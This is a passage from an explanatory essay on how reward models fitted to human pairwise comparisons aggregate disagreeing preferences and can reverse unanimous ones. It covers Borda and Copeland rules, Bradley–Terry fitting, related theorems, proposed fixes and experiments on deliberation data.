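Comparisons between responses don't show how strongly each stakeholder prefers one to another, and the total value of a response depends on this. Suppose two stakeholders slightly prefer b to c and the third strongly prefers c. Their answers would be the same if the two strongly preferred b and the third slightly preferred c, but the total favours c in the first case and b in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem remains when people answer with some randomness, unless the chance of preferring one response to another increases linearly with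 the difference in their value. Bachmann and colleagues add that stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could set the weights.

Borda points avoid the question by giving everyone the same scale, but they depend on which responses are on the list. Without d, the responses a, b and c would tie at three points each. c leads only because d, its defective copy, gives it an extra point from all three stakeholders, while b gains a point from two of them and a from only one. If we also add a flawed copy of b that everyone ranks directly below b, the points run from four down to zero. b then scores 8 and c scores 7, so adding another response that nobody wants changes the winner from c to b.

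A designer could instead recompute the points for each menu, which is the ordinary Borda rule. This restores majority choice on pairs, since the response with more first places wins. But it violates γ (expansion consistency) because it selects b from {a, b, c} and {b, d} but not from the full menu. It also violates α because it selects c from the full menu but not from {b, c}.

### Fitting rewards to comparisons

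Annotators usually don't assign scores. They see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and the developer fits a reward to many such choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers x to y depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(x ≻ y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being chosen over the other. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. This is equivalent to minimising a loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))) over all recorded choices of x over y.

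This makes sense if everyone has the same underlying opinion and sometimes makes mistakes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what the method does when annotators really disagree and the model cannot see who made each choice. They assumed unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a separate reward for every response, and a penalty that keeps the rewards finite. Under these conditions, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics behind this result to Ernst Zermelo, whose work long predates its application to language models.

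At the best fit (ignoring the penalty), each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. In the refund case, the best-fit rewards are 0.53 for c, 0.17 for b, −0.17 for a and −0.53 for d.

| Comparison | Stakeholders who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| c over d | 100% | 74% |
| c over a | 67% | 67% |
| b over d | 67% | 67% |
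| a over b | 67% | 41% |
| b over c | 67% | 41% |
| d over a | 67% | 41% |

The model predicts the wrong majority on three pairs because no single set of rewards can reproduce a cycle. It also hardly distinguishes the unanimous preference from two of the narrow ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes too far in arguing that a pooled reward cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. With only two responses, an even split gives equal rewards and full agreement gives a large gap. With more responses, though, the gap between two of them also depends on how each compares with all the others.

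Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the developer reports the ranking b, a, d, c, b scores 6 Borda points and c only 5, so the developer gets its second choice instead of its third. This false report puts d above c, so the data no longer show that everyone prefers c to d.

### Which comparisons the annotators make

If each response has its own reward and every pair is compared equally often, c always ends up above d. The same is true in Halpern and colleagues' more general version, which draws both responses in each comparison from the same, possibly uneven, distribution. The sampling can still affect the winner, because b overtakes c once the two together make up more than two-thirds of the sample.

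Missing comparisons are a more serious problem. Suppose annotators compare only d with a, a with b, and b with c. The first response in each pair wins two to one, which the model fits exactly by making its reward log 2 higher than the second's. The reward for d is then 3 log 2 higher than the reward for c, so the model predicts that 89% of people prefer d to c, when in fact nobody does. The same chain brings d into the top cycle. If annotators also compare c with d, the model correctly ranks c above d only if they compare that pair more than a third as often as each of the other three.

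Some developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's preference before fitting the rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted rewards then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the refund case, b and c have two wins each, and a and d have one, so c stays above d. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first beats the second and every response the second beats, so it has more wins.

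### How a learned reward can prefer d

A deployed reward model must score responses it has never seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text instead of storing a separate number for each response. As a result, the rewards of similar responses cannot be set independently.

Suppose the model uses only two features, such as length and amount of legal detail, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The features of a, b and c do not lie on one line, so the model can still give those three any rewards. The defective form, d, is a little shorter than c, and its features lie a tenth of the way from c to b, so its reward must be nine-tenths of c's plus one-tenth of b's.

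If the stakeholders compare all six pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts b 0.09 above c, d 0.01 above c, and a 0.19 below c. The learned reward therefore ranks d above c, although every judgement comparing the two favours c. Nobody notices this error while b is available, because the assistant sends b. If the airline withdraws b, the assistant sends d, and the passenger gets the form with the missing step.

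The two forms, c and d, now have almost the same reward. They average 4.5 Borda points and b has 5, so the fit ranks b above both. It gives d a higher reward than c because d is closer to b. Correcting the order would mean moving b below c, which would worsen the fit for b's comparisons with c and d and improve it only slightly for c against d. In this example the fit ranks d above c whenever d lies less than a fifth of the way from c to b, so an almost identical copy is the hardest case.

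More features would solve this particular problem. Nasipuri and colleagues note that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses if the features are in general position (no three responses on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Three features would therefore be enough for the four responses here. But one reward model has to score the responses to every prompt, and those responses far outnumber its features.

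### The theorem behind the example

No linear rewards with only two features could produce all three refund rankings, which might explain why the linear model fails on them. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting one linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference even when every annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward over the same features and the developer sees every annotator's complete ranking.

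The theorem covers more than the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss must be a convex function of the less preferred response's reward minus the preferred one's. It must be lower at some point than it is at zero, and it must either never decrease or be strictly convex. Logistic, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions.

The proof starts with three responses whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. With a majority of two-thirds, the Bradley–Terry fit puts a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and none on the second. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The third response's copy has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The minority prefers this copy because they dislike the first feature, and the majority prefers it because they care enough about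 the second. The fitted reward gives the second feature too little weight, so it ranks the copy below the original. Adding copies that are close enough to the originals barely changes the fit, so the error remains.

Nasipuri and colleagues report that the published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem.

Using only majority verdicts helps when every response has its own reward, but not when the reward must be linear. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that computes a linear reward from only the majority winner of each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Some majority rankings are impossible for a linear reward, so the rule must contradict some majorities, and its input does not distinguish unanimous majorities from the rest.

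### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the flexibility of real reward models, which are neural networks, does not by itself guarantee that the problem goes away. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses and three annotators, two of whom have the same ranking, for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. The annotators agree on only one pair of responses, which are nearly identical. Their disputed comparisons completely determine the polynomial, and it gives the higher reward to the response in this pair that all three annotators rank lower.

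The construction needs eight responses for a quadratic reward and 112 for degree ten, so making a more flexible reward fail takes a larger set of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters are suitably bounded. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their theorems show that datasets causing this failure exist for every size of model, but do not show that ordinary data cause it.

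They also show that this failure does not require disagreement. In their example, a single principle gives a weight of 1 to the second feature and a very small weight to the first, and the overall size of the fitted weights is capped. Two responses differ greatly in the first feature, and a third differs slightly from one of them in both. The fit puts nearly all its limited weight on the first feature, where the differences are large, and misranks the two similar responses. When several annotators disagree, no explicit cap is necessary, because large reward gaps on disputed pairs increase the loss, which keeps the weights small.

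### Changing the data

This explanation suggests adjusting the comparisons so that no direction in the space of features dominates the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this works in an ideal case, where the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and the two responses in every comparison are the same distance apart. The proof also requires that at least two annotators value the features differently and that the loss is convex, smooth, bounded below, nondecreasing, and strictly increasing at zero. Under these conditions, the fitted linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody has compared.

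Under these conditions, an annotator's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and how closely their direction matches that of the annotator's own weights. Suppose the fit reverses a preference that every annotator shares. Tilting the fitted weights towards that preference, without changing their size, brings their direction closer to every annotator's. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original fit could not have been the best.

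The guarantee can fail if the distance between compared responses varies with direction, even when the directions are uniform. A developer can correct the distances by rescaling each difference in features to the same length before fitting. In the two-feature refund case, that alone puts c back above d if a, b and c are equally far apart. Uniform directions are harder to achieve because language models do not generate responses evenly in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, but they do not yet say how many would be enough. Even in the ideal case, the fitted reward can contradict the majority on some pairs when another reward would agree with the majority on every pair.

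### Building the condition into the reward

Another approach is to require the reward to respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which fills a ranking from the top. For each place, the rule considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference or changing the places already filled, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. The number of eligibility checks grows with the square of the number of responses, but each check is a small linear program.

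In the two-feature refund case, b and c have two wins each. A linear reward that put b first would also put d above c, violating the unanimous preference for c over d, so the rule has to put c first. Because d lies between c and b, the rule must then rank d above b, even though two of the three stakeholders prefer b to d.

This rule also requires at least one linear reward that is compatible with every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee that one exists by assuming that each annotator's ranking is linear. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a separate correction, or slack, to each response's linear reward. The designer first removes enough majority preferences to break every cycle. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that makes the corrected rewards satisfy the remaining majority preferences and every unanimous preference. In the refund case,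 removing a's win over b breaks all three cycles and leaves the ranking b, c, d, a.

The slack corrects scores only for responses that were in the data. The deployed model must score new responses with the linear part alone, which may still reverse unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. This reduces violations but requires more slack, and some violations may remain.

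### Experiments with real preferences

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups deliberating on a topic. In each case, five people ranked four statements. The researchers drew samples of 500 cases and fitted one linear reward to all 2,000 statements in each sample, using 768 features from a standard text-embedding model.

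| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with a penalty for the linear part's errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These figures describe the linear part without the slack. They show that Pareto failures occur, though not often, when researchers fit a linear reward to real rankings from a small group. The averages also imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, whereas five people ranking at random would agree on only one pair in 16. Small groups judging AI-written text may therefore agree on many more pairs than they would by chance, which means there are more pairs on which a reward can violate the Pareto condition.

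The improvement from 2.24% to 0.44% is less certain to carry over to a deployed system. Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same comparisons they had used for fitting, so the results do not show how any of the methods would rank new statements. They also kept the text-embedding model fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared a single pooled reward with a method that keeps groups' preferences separate during reward learning. In a controlled setting without noise, separating them raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is evidence that pooling can neglect minorities, but not that it violates unanimous preferences, which a pooled reward could respect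 while serving one group badly.

### From the reward to the reply

The effect of a wrongly ordered pair depends on how the system uses the reward. With best-of-n selection, the assistant sends the response with the highest reward, however small its lead. In the two-feature example, d's reward is 0.01 higher than c's, so the assistant sends d every time it chooses between those two forms.

Training the language model against the reward has a smaller effect, because training usually penalizes departures from a reference model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly the reward influences training. With β at 1, a reward lead of 0.01 raises the odds of d against c by only about 1%.

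For the same reason, a correct reward does not stop the model from sending d. When each response had its own reward, c's lead over d was 1.06. If the reference model writes c and d equally often and β is 1, then when the trained model sends one of the two, it still sends the defective d 26% of the time. Raising β to 5 lowers this to about 0.5%, but it also magnifies any mistakes in the reward.
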